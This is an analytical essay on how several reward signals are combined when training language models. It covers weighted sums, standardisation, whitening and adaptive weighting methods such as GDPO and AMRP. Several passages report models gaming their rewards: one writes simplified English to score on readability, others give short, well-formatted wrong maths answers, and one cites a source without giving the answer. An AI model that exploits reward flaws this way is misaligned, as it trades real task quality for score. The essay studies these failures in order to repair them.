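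The problem disappears if all objectives share a discount factor, or if each answer receives all its scores once, at the end. It matters more for agents that act over many steps. Pitis proposes letting the reward depend on the past, which requires one extra parameter per objective.

### Asking for the same trade twice

Decision analysts help people choose between options with several attributes, such as the cost and safety of an airport, and they have their own test for adding. The decision theorist Fishburn proved that if someone is indifferent between any two gambles that give each attribute's levels the same probabilities, however the levels occur together, her utility has the form φ₁(x₁) + … + φₙ(xₙ), where each φₖ is a function of one attribute. Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa made this condition standard in their textbook *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976), under the name *additive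 independence*. The two models that both average 0.5 on safety and usefulness are such a pair of gambles. Because the functions φₖ can have any shape, the condition supports adding suitably transformed scores, but not necessarily raw ones.

Most people find gambles over several attributes hard to judge. *A simple trade-off condition for additive multiattribute utility* (1997) offers an easier test for a common model in which attributes may interact, and it needs only two judgements about trade-offs. With two attributes whose separate utilities are u₁ and u₂, the model is

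U = k₁u₁ + k₂u₂ + k₁₂u₁u₂,

which is additive if k₁₂ is zero. The amount of u₁ that makes up for losing a small unit of u₂ is (k₂ + k₁₂u₁)/(k₁ + k₁₂u₂). If u₁ stays put while u₂ changes, this rate also changes unless k₁₂ is zero, so comparing the acceptable trade at two levels of u₂ reveals the interaction.

A developer can use the same idea on raw scores. Suppose a reply scores 0.6 on clarity and 0.9 on safety. She asks how much clarity would have to rise to make up for a fall in safety to 0.8, then asks the same about a fall from 0.5 to 0.4, with clarity still starting at 0.6. If her answers are 0.1 and 0.3, the first implies equal weights, while the second implies a safety weight three times the clarity weight. No single weighting fits both answers, so the two objectives, as scaled, are not perfect substitutes. If she decides that no rise in clarity would be enough, no finite safety weight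 represents her view at that level. Matching answers are weaker evidence, since her exchange rate could still change at levels she didn't ask about, so she should include scores as low as training might produce.

When the answers differ, she needs to know whether a nonlinear transformation of the safety score would fix the problem. To find out, she can repeat the questions for a correct reply and an incorrect one. *Multiattribute Utility Functions Satisfying Mutual Preferential Independence* (2015) describes the relevant condition, which is that trade-offs among any of the attributes don't depend on the levels of the others. If clarity is worth a lot in a correct reply and nothing in an incorrect one, the condition fails, and no transformation of the separate scores will make their sum right.

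Passing this test is not enough when outcomes are uncertain. A product of positive scores passes it, because its logarithm is a sum of logarithms, which ranks individual replies in the same order. But the product fails the gamble test, and averaging the product can rank two models differently from averaging the sum of logarithms. Since training maximises averages, the developer needs to ask about gambles as well.

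In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization* (Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2026), surgeons and computer scientists used this kind of questioning for heart transplants. They asked people to compare overall results of an allocation system, including deaths on the waiting list, survival after transplant, travel and equity. Each participant answered about 40 questions, from which an algorithm estimated the weights of a linear utility. A policy optimised for the combined weights achieved 95% of the best value possible with hindsight, compared with 66% for current US policy.

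Zilberstein and colleagues also tried language models that predicted people's choices from their answers and written explanations, and none was more accurate than the linear utility. That is some evidence for adding, though a comparison with a utility that had curvature or interactions between objectives would have been a more direct test. They also defend linearity on practical grounds. They prove that finding the best outcome for even two people, if their preferences are unrestricted except that more of each objective is never worse, can take an amount of communication that grows exponentially with the number of objectives. A sum needs only one weight per objective. However, the 95% figure measures success by the elicited sum, so it doesn't show that the sum was the right goal.

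### Outcomes that no weights select

An outcome is *Pareto-optimal* if no available alternative improves one objective without making another worse. Maximising a sum with positive weights always gives a Pareto-optimal outcome. This is an advantage of adding objectives, though maximising a product of positive scores has it too. However, some Pareto-optimal outcomes do not maximise the sum under any choice of weights.

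Reply A is an example, since no weights give it a higher total than both C and D. Each reply scores the same on correctness as on clarity, so we can write its scores as a pair, with that shared score first and safety second. A is (0.8, 0.8), C is (1.0, 0.5) and D is (0.7, 1.0). All three are Pareto-optimal, but on a graph A lies below the straight line from C to D, in a concave part of the Pareto front. A comes closest to winning when safety has a weight of 1.2 and correctness and clarity each have a weight of 1. A then totals 2.56, while C and D tie at 2.60.

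Randomising removes this gap if only averages matter. A model that writes C 35% of the time and D 65% of the time averages 0.805 on correctness and clarity and 0.825 on safety, which beats A on every objective. Language models already choose their outputs at random, so such a mixture is possible in principle. But the weights don't favour this mixture over others, because at the weights where C and D tie, every mixture of the two has the same total, including C alone. With a KL penalty, the ideal update keeps C and D in the same proportion as in the starting model, which may be unrelated to the proportion the developer wants.

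Randomising also doesn't help the person who reads a particular reply. In the 35/65 mixture, about a third of users get a reply with a safety score of 0.5, while a model that always writes A never scores below 0.8. A developer who cares about each reply has good reason to choose A, but she can't get A by maximising any weighted sum.

In *Reward is enough* (2021), David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton proposed that maximising a single reward could produce every ability associated with intelligence. They noted that one number can represent a weighted combination of objectives. In *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021), Vamplew, Smith and colleagues replied that linear weights miss solutions in concave regions of the Pareto front and that no single number can represent a strict order of priority. They added that food is worth more to animals when they are hungry, so if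 the brain measures different rewards on a common scale, their relative values change.

Concave regions are a problem for weighted sums more than for single numbers in general. The product ranks A above both C and D, so a single number can select A. A single reward can also allow exchange rates to change, as long as it isn't a fixed sum. Strict priority is a better objection, because no real-valued function can represent it when scores vary continuously. With a limited number of score levels, a large weight is enough to put individual answers in priority order. If safety moves in steps of 0.1 and correctness and clarity each run from 0 to 1 with a weight of 1, any safety weight above 20 puts safety first. The other two scores then have little influence on the advantages whenever safety varies within a group.

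Vamplew and colleagues' practical argument is stronger. An agent that learns about each objective separately can adapt quickly when priorities change and can report which trade-off led to a bad decision. A developer who trains on a sum can save and inspect the separate scores, but she generally has to train the agent further to change the weights.

Eckersley, in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, argues that systems making high-stakes decisions about human lives should not have an objective function in the strict sense. He starts from theorems in population ethics showing that no complete ranking of possible populations can satisfy a few plausible principles together. Setting an exchange rate between total and average wellbeing doesn't help, he argues, because a rate that seems sensible today would let the total far outweigh the average if the population became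 much larger. He suggests allowing some pairs of outcomes to be incomparable, or assigning probabilities to different rankings, so that the system can ask for human supervision in hard cases.

Products and minimums share this weakness, since they also rank every pair of outcomes. The theorems concern populations that vary in size, whereas each reply has a fixed number of scores. Eckersley expects similar results for other competing goals but doesn't prove them. Swamping can still happen with rewards if a score with no upper limit, such as a count of facts mentioned, is added to scores that stop at 1.

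### Favourable cases

Adding makes most sense when several scores are noisy measurements of the same thing. If two graders both estimate correctness and make independent errors, a high score from one should offset a low score from the other, because they are conflicting evidence about one quality. The most accurate weighted average weights each grader in inverse proportion to the variance of its errors. For graders whose errors have standard deviations of 0.1 and 0.2, the weights are 0.8 and 0.2, and the average's error has a standard deviation of about 0.09. A developer can check whether this case applies by looking at answers on which the graders disagree. If one grader is usually mistaken, they are measuring the same thing, but if both are usually right, they are measuring different things, and adding their scores trades one objective against another. Averaging doesn't remove errors that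 the graders share, and training can exploit those errors.

A sum can also stand in for a curved aggregator when the scores stay close to an acceptable point. For any smooth aggregator U, a small change in the scores gives

ΔU ≈ (∂U/∂r₁)Δr₁ + … + (∂U/∂rₙ)Δrₙ,

so the right weights are the slopes of U at that point. Suppose the developer really cares about the product of the three scores and starts from reply A, where all the slopes are equal. Raising correctness and clarity by 0.02 each and lowering safety by 0.04 leaves the sum unchanged and lowers the product by only 0.001. A change ten times as large leads to reply B (correctness 1.0, safety 0.4, clarity 1.0), which has the same sum as A but a product lower by 0.112. The error grows roughly with the square of the change. What has to be small is the spread of scores among the answers that training compares, and not merely the movement of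 the averages. If a group contains both A and B, equal weights will treat them as equally good even if the model's average scores have barely moved.

Adding is also reasonable when one score can make up for only a small loss in another. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) trains search agents on the quality of their final answers plus a bonus for progress in finding evidence. Answer quality is an F1 score from 0 to 1, which measures overlap with a reference answer. The bonus is at most 0.25, so a fully correct answer always outranks one that scores zero, even if the wrong answer came from a better search. The bonus can still reverse smaller differences. For example, an answer with an F1 of 0.6 and a full bonus beats one with 0.8 and no bonus. Before using the bonus in training, the paper tests several sizes on 3,840 saved attempts and counts how often each would reverse the order of two answers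 or change the sign of an advantage. When every answer in a group has the same F1 score, the agent learns only from differences in the bonus, even if all the answers are wrong.

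## What rescaling and decorrelating rewards changes, and what it does not

Equal weights don't give rewards equal influence if their scores have different spreads. The usual remedy is to standardise each reward before adding it, by subtracting its mean μₖ and dividing by its standard deviation sₖ. The total becomes

R = w₁(r₁ − μ₁)/s₁ + … + wₙ(rₙ − μₙ)/sₙ.

Subtracting the mean doesn't affect which answer wins, but dividing by the standard deviation can, because each raw score now has a coefficient of wₖ/sₖ. The exchange rate changes from wⱼ/wᵢ to

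(wⱼ/sⱼ)/(wᵢ/sᵢ) = (wⱼ/wᵢ) · (sᵢ/sⱼ).

Within a given batch, this exchange rate is still constant, whether the safety score is 0.9 or 0.1. But the developer no longer sets it alone, because it also depends on how widely the scores vary.

Among the painkiller replies, A scores 0.8 on correctness, safety and clarity, B scores 1.0, 0.4 and 1.0, and C scores 1.0, 0.5 and 1.0. Safety has a standard deviation of 0.21 in this group, while correctness and clarity each have one of 0.12. With equal weights, standardising therefore reduces the value of a unit of safety from 1 unit of clarity to 0.55. The standardised totals are −1.19 for A, 0.35 for B and 0.83 for C, so B now ranks above A, which is safer and had the same raw total. The weight on safety at which A overtakes C rises from 1.33 to 2.40.

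Standardising means the developer doesn't have to worry about units. If she doubles the clarity scale, its standard deviation also doubles and the standardised scores stay the same. But the ranking of two replies now depends on which other replies are in the group. If she replaces C with a muddled reply that scores 0.2 on correctness, 0.6 on safety and 0.2 on clarity, then correctness and clarity vary more than safety does, and A beats B by 1.04, although neither has changed.

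The exchange rate between rewards also changes as the model learns. A pass-or-fail score with pass rate p has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)), which is largest at p = 0.5. Suppose a model passes a safety check 90% of the time, and the developer standardises scores over the whole batch. If the pass rate falls to 50%, the standard deviation rises from 0.3 to 0.5, and a pass is worth only 60% as much as before. So as safety worsens, the model loses less reward by failing a check, until the pass rate drops below half. If the pass rate rises from 90% to 99%, a pass becomes worth about three times as much.

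This effect is mostly absent in small groups. In the unreviewed preprint *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization*, Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues (2026) point out that a pass-or-fail score in a group of four has a standard deviation of either 0.50 or 0.58 whenever the answers differ at all. Standardising within groups therefore mainly changes the relative weights of continuous scores.

### High-variance rewards

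The argument for standardising is that the data also determine how much each objective matters when the scores are left raw. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) prove in the preprint *MO-GRPO* that if the rewards are uncorrelated and the group is large, the correlation between a reward and GRPO's advantage is that reward's standard deviation divided by the standard deviation of the summed rewards. For two rewards with standard deviations of 1 and 5, the correlations are 0.20 and 0.98, so the second reward almost entirely determines the update. If the developer standardises both rewards first, each correlation is 0.71.

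The main experiment trained small language models (about 3 billion parameters) to translate English into easily readable Japanese or Chinese. One reward was BLEURT, a learned measure of how well a translation matches a reference, and the other was an automatic readability score, which varied more. Under GRPO, a Llama model's Japanese readability score rose from 0.67 to 0.90 while its BLEURT score fell from 0.65 to 0.60, because it wrote simplified English instead of Japanese and the readability formula scored this highly. A separate judge model, GPT-4o-mini, rated the trained model's output better than the original model's only 36% of the time. With standardised rewards, readability rose to 0.69 and BLEURT to 0.66, and the judge rated the trained model's output better 69% of the time.

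In the Chinese version, 14.7% of the Llama model's outputs were not in Chinese before training. Training with GRPO raised this to 68.7%, while training with the standardised version cut it to 5.6%. However, when Ichihara and colleagues added a large penalty for output in the wrong language, GRPO's figure dropped to 1.2%, and its win rate with the judge rose to 71.5%, compared with 74.0% for the standardised version. Repairing the faulty reward therefore gave most of the benefit of standardising in this task.

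Standardising works best when a large spread is mostly noise. In one of the paper's simulations, an agent chose among 50 options, and three rewards reported roughly the same underlying value with noise of standard deviation 10, 1 and 0.1. GRPO learned slowly or not at all from the two more precise rewards, while the standardised version learned from all three. In the painkiller example, safety has a large spread because the replies really differ in safety, but standardising lowers its weight in the same way. A standard deviation doesn't separate real differences from noise, and neither of them measures how important a reward is.

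Giving rewards equal influence also does not resolve a conflict between them. Ichihara and colleagues also trained models on a reward model that favours long answers together with a reward for staying near a reference length. GRPO raised a Qwen model's reward-model score from 5.55 to 5.81 and lowered its length score from 0.42 to 0.36. With standardised rewards, the scores ended at 5.51 and 0.44, close to where they started. They regard staying near the original model as the right outcome when both rewards matter. That is reasonable if the developer wants neither objective to suffer, but standardising would produce much the same result if she cared ten times as much about quality as about length and had left the weights equal.

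### Standardising within each group

GDPO, proposed by Liu and colleagues in an unreviewed NVIDIA preprint, standardises each reward within its group before adding, to reduce aliasing. It then normalises across the batch, which keeps the totals from growing with the number of rewards. In the earlier example of two answers and two pass-or-fail tests, GRPO gave the same advantages whether the totals were (0, 1) or (0, 2). Under GDPO, before the batch step, (0, 1) still gives advantages of −0.71 and 0.71, but (0, 2) gives −1.41 and 1.41, so an answer that wins on both tests gets twice the advantage of an answer that wins on only one.

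GDPO doesn't remove aliasing altogether. The totals (1, 2) still give the same advantages as (0, 1), because the answers differ on only one test in both cases. With equal weights, GDPO also gives zero advantages, as GRPO does, to a group of three answers that score (1, 1, 0) on one test and (0, 0, 1) on the other, although Liu and colleagues expect non-zero ones. The standardised scores for the two tests are (0.58, 0.58, −1.15) and (−0.58, −0.58, 1.15), which cancel exactly when added.

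In *BalCapRLa*, an Apple preprint on image captioning, Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026) prove a version of the result for continuous scores. If the other answers in a group stay fixed, GRPO gives the same advantage to any two profiles with the same raw total, but standardising each score separately generally doesn't. They report that separate standardising improved captions scored on accuracy, completeness and language quality. Answers whose *standardised* scores have the same total still receive the same advantage, though. Standardising changes the rate at which one score can make up for another, and therefore which profiles are treated as equal.

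Liu and colleagues first tested GDPO on tool use, where a model must call the right function with the right arguments. The correctness reward ran from −3 to 3 and the format reward was 0 or 1. Averaged over five runs, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model reached 32.8% accuracy and 80.7% correct format under GDPO, compared with 30.2% and 76.3% under GRPO. The gains were smaller for a 3-billion-parameter model, which reached 40.9% accuracy and 82.2% correct format under GDPO, compared with 39.2% and 81.6% under GRPO. A model trained with GRPO but without its division by the standard deviation of the total reward never learned the format.

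The mathematics experiments rewarded correct answers and responses of at most 4,000 tokens. The table gives results on AIME, a hard competition exam.

| Model | Accuracy before training | GRPO | GDPO | Too long before training | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8% | 23.1% | 29.4% | 91.5% | 10.8% | 6.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4% | 50.2% | 53.1% | 85.6% | 2.1% | 0.2% |
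| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.7% | 54.6% | 56.9% | 71.3% | 2.5% | 0.1% |

GDPO beat GRPO on both objectives for all three models, though GRPO was slightly more accurate on some easier tests. But every model was less accurate on AIME after GDPO than before training. GDPO still traded accuracy for brevity, but at a better rate than GRPO. In the smallest model's training run, both methods reached an almost perfect length score within about 100 steps as correctness dipped. Correctness then recovered more under GDPO, while under GRPO it began to fall again after about 400 steps.

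Changing the weights had little effect. For the 7-billion-parameter model, lowering the length weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong AIME answers by at most 1.3 percentage points, and only a weight of 0.25 clearly relaxed the limit. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the length reward being much easier to earn than the correctness reward. Their solution gives the length reward only to correct answers, which is a gate rather than a rescaling. Even with standardised rewards, then, a weight of 0.5 may not make an objective half as influential on the finished model.

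### Failures that every answer shares

Suppose a model writes eight replies to a question about medication, and all eight leave out the same warning and score 0.4 on safety. Each score equals the group mean, so each standardised safety score is zero. The update reinforces whichever replies are clearest and most correct, just as it would if all eight had scored 1.0 on safety. The same happens in GRPO, because subtracting the group's mean total also cancels any score the replies share.

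Olaleye and colleagues ran into a case of this by accident. In an early maths run, their format reward checked whether answers were in JSON, a data format that maths solutions don't use. Every answer failed, so the format reward stayed at zero throughout and contributed nothing to training.

This blind spot is largest for the prompts where a model does worst. If only 5% of its replies to a prompt are safe, about 66% of groups of eight contain no safe reply. It is also large when failures are rare. A model that fails 1% of the time produces no failure in about 92% of groups of eight, and in those groups only the other objectives affect the update.

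A group whose scores are almost equal has the opposite problem. As with GRPO's totals, the division hides how small the differences are, so safety goes from having no influence to having full influence as soon as two replies score, say, 0.40 and 0.41. Olaleye and colleagues suspect that GDPO fitted noise of this kind in their tool-use experiments, where the length reward varied only between 0.61 and about 0.76 among answers that earned any credit for accuracy.

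When every answer in a group is equally unsafe, comparing them only with each other gives no safety signal. Comparing each answer with the whole batch partly fixes this. Eight equally unsafe replies then all get negative standardised safety scores if the rest of the batch is safer. The update lowers the probability of all eight and shifts it to replies the model didn't generate, but without indicating which of those would be safe. Batch comparison also tends to favour answers to easy prompts over those to hard ones, regardless of how good each answer is for its prompt.

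### Whitening

Standardised rewards may still be correlated. If a rubric score and a reward-model score both reflect fluency, adding them counts fluency twice. If two rewards conflict, adding them cancels part of each. Whitening removes these correlations. Let z be the list of an answer's standardised rewards and Σ their correlation matrix. The whitened rewards are Σ^(−1/2)z, where Σ^(−1/2) is the symmetric matrix whose square is the inverse of Σ. This matrix keeps each whitened reward as close as possible to one of the original rewards.

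RDPO, which Bai and colleagues used to train LongCat-Flash, rescales each reward by sorting the answers in a group, compressing the gaps between neighbouring scores with a logarithm, and spreading the answers along a bell curve in proportion to the compressed gaps. With the compression setting at 1, a gap equal to the reward's interquartile range across the batch counts as 0.69, and a gap six times as large counts as 1.95. This keeps a stray score from dominating the group, but it also softens the penalty for a single answer that is far less safe than the rest.

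RDPO then whitens the rewards that apply to each task, using a running estimate of their covariances, and adds them with equal weights. Bai and colleagues describe whitening as a practical way to reduce redundancy that is not guaranteed to remove every correlation.

Whitening can turn a fall in average safety into a rise. Suppose three standardised rewards measure safety, helpfulness and clarity. Safety has a correlation of −0.6 with each of the other two, which have a correlation of 0.5 with each other. The covariance of safety with the plain sum is 1 − 0.6 − 0.6 = −0.2, so average safety falls under the covariance rule for small training steps. With the whitened sum, the rewards' covariances are the entries of Σ^(1/2)**1**, where Σ is their covariance matrix and **1** is a column of ones. These are about 0.33 for safety and 0.86 for each of the others, so average safety rises.

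But the same thing could have been done with weights. The whitened sum equals

1.96 × safety + 1.36 × helpfulness + 1.36 × clarity,

which ranks replies exactly as a plain sum does with a weight of 1.44 on safety and 1 on each of the others. Any safety weight above 1.2 would have kept average safety from falling at this step. Whitening found a suitable weight automatically, and it will update the weight when the correlations change.

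Even so, whitening doesn't guarantee that the average of every reward rises. Suppose helpfulness has a weight of 1 and safety a weight of 0.5. In a plain sum of standardised rewards, average safety falls if the correlation between the two is below −0.5. Whitening lowers that threshold to −0.8.

Whether whitening corrects a mistake depends on what the weights were supposed to mean, as Olaleye and colleagues acknowledge. If a weight is the value of one unit of the raw reward, correlated rewards need no correction, because two good things don't become less valuable by occurring together. If the weights are for the separate components behind the rewards, whitening applies them as intended. A developer might instead want each reward's covariance with the total to match its weight, which requires multiplying the weights by Σ^(−1), a stronger correction than whitening.

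Whitening only partly removes double counting. As the correlation between two equally weighted scores approaches 1, whitening reduces their combined weight from 2 to about 1.41, while the stronger correction reduces it to 1. If the scores are duplicates, averaging them is simpler.

The evidence for RDPO is mixed and comes from an unreviewed technical report. On a smaller model from the LongCat family, RDPO raised a score for following instructions to 83.6, compared with 78.6 for GDPO. But a creative-writing score fell from 30.1 to 26.1 under GRPO, 24.0 under GDPO and 21.5 under RDPO. The bell-curve step alone gave 27.5 and whitening alone gave 25.2, so combining them in RDPO lowered the score more than either did alone.

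On the full LongCat-Flash model, the creative-writing score rose from 70.6 to 82.5 under GRPO and to 89.0 under RDPO. Some coding and knowledge scores were lower under RDPO than under GRPO or before training. Bai and colleagues report no GDPO run and no separate tests of the two steps at this scale, so the gains can't be credited to whitening. They also report that RDPO keeps a higher score than GDPO on their own measure of "effective information efficiency", but that measure penalises correlation between rewards, which whitening removes.

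Before transforming any rewards, they reduce the secondary rewards of answers that do badly on the main task, to stop "auxiliary signals from compensating for failures in core requirements". So they don't rely on whitening to limit compensation either.

### When whitening reverses a reward

Whitening can also give a reward a negative coefficient. Take two standardised rewards with a correlation of 0.8 and weights w₁ and w₂. The coefficients in the whitened sum are

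v₁ = 1.49w₁ − 0.75w₂ and v₂ = 1.49w₂ − 0.75w₁,

so v₂ is negative whenever w₂ is less than half of w₁. If helpfulness has a weight of 1 and safety a weight of 0.4, the coefficients are 1.19 and −0.15. Of two equally helpful replies, the less safe one now gets the higher total. Average safety may still rise for a while, because helpful replies tend to be safe ones, but the model can gain by breaking that link.

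Olaleye and colleagues prove that, with two rewards, the one with the smaller weight gets a negative coefficient exactly when their correlation exceeds 2w₁w₂/(w₁² + w₂²). With equal weights the threshold is 1, so no reversal can happen, but one can happen with three equally weighted rewards. If an overall quality score has the same correlation with two other scores, which are themselves uncorrelated, its coefficient turns negative when that correlation exceeds two thirds. This range is narrow, since such a correlation can't be higher than about 0.71, but the reversal is a risk when adding a general quality score to scores for its parts.

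A reversal happened in one of their maths experiments, where correctness had a weight of 1 and correct format a weight of 0.3, so the threshold correlation was 0.55. The format reward counted only if the answer was right, which made the two rewards nearly identical, with a correlation of about 0.98 early in training. Under whitening, the average format reward fell from 0.67 at step 10 to 0.13 at step 500, while correctness rose from 0.68 to 0.81. With GDPO, both ended at 0.86. The correlation within each batch had dropped to about 0.41 by step 50, but the running estimate changed so slowly that the format coefficient was still negative then.

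The method WAS-PO didn't do well on tool use either. The table compares it with GDPO on the same 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. Training reward is the weighted total of the rewards, averaged over the run, and its maximum depends on the number of rewards.

| Rewards | Training reward, GDPO | Training reward, WAS-PO | Accuracy on new prompts, GDPO | Accuracy on new prompts, WAS-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
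| 2 | 0.985 | 0.970 | 0.474 | 0.457 |
| 3 | 1.089 | 1.130 | 0.446 | 0.438 |
| 4 | 1.257 | 1.306 | 0.516 | 0.486 |

With three or four rewards, WAS-PO had a higher total in every paired run and slightly lower accuracy on new prompts. The accuracy difference for three rewards is small enough to be chance, and the figures for four rewards come from only two runs. With four rewards, plain GRPO was at least as accurate as GDPO. Whitening may not be the cause of these differences, because WAS-PO also standardises over the batch instead of within groups, and Olaleye and colleagues tested the two changes separately only with two rewards. They do not recommend the method for improving accuracy.

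The average correlations over training suggest that some of the tool-use rewards also had negative coefficients, but there was no collapse like the one in the maths run. This is probably because the length reward could vary only slightly among answers that earned any accuracy credit, so the model had little to gain from the negative coefficients. In the maths run, the model could abandon the format without losing correctness. Olaleye and colleagues ran no experiments with safety rewards, but they advise against whitening one unless its coefficient can't go below zero. A developer can easily check for negative coefficients by logging the coefficients at every step.

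### Why the objectives remain perfect substitutes

Centring, rescaling and whitening are all linear, apart from the constants they subtract. Write such a step as multiplying the centred rewards by a matrix T. Adding the results with weights w gives

R = wᵀT(r − μ) = v₁r₁ + … + vₙrₙ + constant, where v = Tᵀw.

This is another weighted sum of the original scores, with exchange rate vⱼ/vᵢ. The developer may have to recompute v for each batch or group, but within any one comparison the rate is the same whether a reply is nearly perfect on safety or dangerous. As long as the coefficients are positive, the objectives are still perfect substitutes at the new rate.

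The limits of a plain sum therefore remain. No positive coefficients rank reply A above both C and D (correctness 0.7, safety 1.0, clarity 0.7), so rescaling and decorrelating cannot do so either as long as the coefficients stay positive. In the three-reward case where whitening turned a fall in average safety into a rise, a reply three standard deviations below average on safety still gets an above-average total if it is 2.2 standard deviations above average on both helpfulness and clarity.

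## How one objective collapses while the total rises

When one objective collapses while the total rises, there are three possible explanations, and each calls for a different repair:

- The sum ranks lopsided answers above balanced ones. Training is doing its job, and the developer needs other weights or another aggregator.
- The sum ranks balanced answers higher, but the model settles on answers that earn the easy rewards and stops producing better ones. The developer needs to change how the model trains.
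- The sum leaves the objective out, so nothing in the total protects it. The developer needs another reward.

To check whether the sum ranks answers badly or the model is stuck, a developer can take some answers that are good in every respect, perhaps from an earlier version of the model, and compute their totals with the training weights. In the painkiller example, reply A scores 0.8 on correctness, safety and clarity, for a total of 2.4, while reply C scores 1.0, 0.5 and 1.0, for a total of 2.5. A model that moves from A to C is following the sum, which ranks C higher. If the model could also write a reply that scores 0.9 on everything, for a total of 2.7, but still kept producing C, it would be stuck.

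### Short wrong answers in the right format

Yuan and colleagues trained language models on 10,000 maths problems with three rewards, each from 0 to 1. The accuracy reward is for a correct final answer, and the format reward is for a block of reasoning followed by a block containing the answer. The length reward is 1 up to 2,800 tokens and falls to 0 at 3,000, where generation stops. They used GRPO with groups of eight answers, and their baseline gave every reward a fixed weight of 1.

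In one baseline run, the average total reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 between steps 35 and 40, while the accuracy reward fell from 0.258 to 0.090. The combined format and length rewards rose by 0.696, from 1.187 to 1.883, which more than offset the 0.168 loss in accuracy. The model had started writing very short, well-formatted answers that were wrong, and these soon dominated its output.

Yuan and colleagues trace this to aliasing, followed by what they call *shortcut lock-in*. The model learns format and length first because they are easier, and correct answers then become too rare for training to reinforce. Suppose a group has seven short, well-formatted wrong answers that total 2 each, and one correct answer that fails on format and length and totals 1. The correct answer gets an advantage of −2.47 and the others get 0.35, so the update discourages the only correct answer. The harm here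 comes from the ranking, not from aliasing, because the totals differ. A correct answer that also passed the other two checks would total 3 and get an advantage of 2.47, but the model writes fewer and fewer of them. If all problems were equally hard, a drop in accuracy from 25.8% to 9.0% would reduce the share of groups containing a correct answer from 91% to 53%.

The table shows results for Qwen3-4B-Instruct, averaged over three test sets of increasing difficulty (MATH-500, AMC and AIME). AMRP, Yuan and colleagues' method, adjusts the weights during training. DRBO is an earlier adaptive method, and the version used here favours the rewards that have recently improved most.

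| Model | Accuracy | Format | Length | Average of the three | Lowest of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 55.92 | 25.58 | 56.42 | 45.97 | 25.58 |
| Fixed sum | 37.53 | 94.36 | 94.18 | 75.35 | 37.53 |
| DRBO | 51.15 | 95.59 | 95.48 | 80.74 | 51.15 |
| AMRP | 60.72 | 70.19 | 69.34 | 66.75 | 60.72 |

The model trained on the fixed sum lost a third of its accuracy, but its plain average score rose from 45.97 to 75.35. A developer who judged the models by that average would prefer the fixed sum to AMRP. Adding up the scores in an evaluation hides the loss of accuracy, just as adding them up in the reward does. The developer would prefer AMRP to the fixed sum only if she weighted accuracy at least 2.1 times as heavily as each of the other criteria. To prefer AMRP to DRBO, she would have to weight accuracy about 5.4 times as heavily.

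These figures suggest that the fixed-sum model took the shortcut partly because training got stuck and partly because the shortcut scored higher. DRBO's model beats the fixed-sum model on all three averages, so its weighted total is higher under any positive weights, but training on the fixed sum failed to find it. On MATH-500, AMRP's model also has a higher equal-weight total than the fixed-sum model, 2.72 to 2.65. On AIME, however, the shortcut earns the higher total. The fixed-sum model scores 1.94 with 7% accuracy, while AMRP's model scores 1.16 with 32% accuracy.

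The token limit explains why. A short guess in the required format earns 2 points whether or not it is correct. A full attempt earns 3 if it reaches the correct answer in time and close to nothing if it runs out of tokens. A full attempt therefore has the higher expected reward only if it succeeds more than two thirds of the time. Before training, the model's average length score on AIME was 0.26, so most attempts probably hit the limit.

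The training algorithm also matters. With the same fixed weights, average accuracy fell 18.4 points under GRPO but only 3.4 under GDPO, which standardises each reward separately, and 1.6 under PPO. The PPO model learned much less about format, so there was less format gain to come at the expense of accuracy. The smaller drop under GDPO is some evidence that aliasing contributes to the loss of accuracy. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (Song, Wu et al., 2026) gives aliasing as a reason to rank answers on each reward separately when training a dialogue agent for dementia care.

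The fixed sum did not always cause collapse in Yuan and colleagues' experiments. With it, the average accuracy of an older maths model, DeepSeek-Math-7B, rose from 8.5% to 15.9%. When they trained models to be helpful, correct and coherent, all three scores rose because the learned rewards were highly correlated. The failure was clearer in long answers with citations. On ELI5, a set of open-ended questions, a Llama model's citation score rose from 38.9 to 71.7 while correctness fell from 21.7 to 14.8. In one example of this kind of failure, a model had a source naming Rob Davies as the answer. It cited the source and fluently described a government department, but never gave his name.

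### Moving weight to the rewards that lag

AMRP, short for Adaptive Multi-Reward Projection, keeps the weighted sum but recalculates the weights during training. For each reward it tracks a running mean μ, a running standard deviation σ and the latest change in the mean, Δ. It then multiplies three factors:

- shortfall, softplus(k_s(μ̄ − μ)), where μ̄ is the average of all the means;
- volatility, 1 + λσ/(μ + ε), where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero;
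- progress, softplus(−k_pΔ).

Softplus(x) is ln(1 + eˣ), a smooth function that is always positive. AMRP rescales the products so that the weights average 1. A reward gains weight if its mean is lower than the others', if it varies a lot relative to its level, or if it has stopped improving.

Suppose accuracy averages 0.09 and the other two pass-or-fail rewards average 0.94, roughly as in the collapsed run, and all three averages are steady. With the default settings for maths (k_s = 5 and λ = 1), accuracy gets a weight of about 2.87 and each of the others about 0.065. A correct answer that fails on format and length then totals 2.87, while a wrong answer that passes both totals 0.13. This reverses the ranking that caused the lock-in. The objectives are still perfect substitutes at any one step, but the rate at which one substitutes for another changes as the averages change.

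Better fixed weights might achieve much of this. Yuan and colleagues tried weights of 1.5 on accuracy and 0.75 on each of the others. Accuracy averaged 45.9%, and format and length were also better than with equal weights. At those weights, a correct answer that fails the other two checks scores the same as the shortcut. A heavier weight on accuracy would rank every correct answer above every wrong one, but they report no such run.

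The results are from single runs, and the smaller differences may be noise. AIME has 30 distinct problems and AMC has 83. Yuan and colleagues count each problem 32 times, but the model always picks its most likely next token, so the copies add little information. The standard error of average accuracy is therefore roughly three points. The 23-point gap between AMRP and the fixed sum is far larger than this error, but the drops of 3.6 to 4.5 points from removing any one of the three factors are not. Other settings of AMRP gave accuracies from 54.5% to 59.1%, the lowest of which is slightly below the untrained model's.

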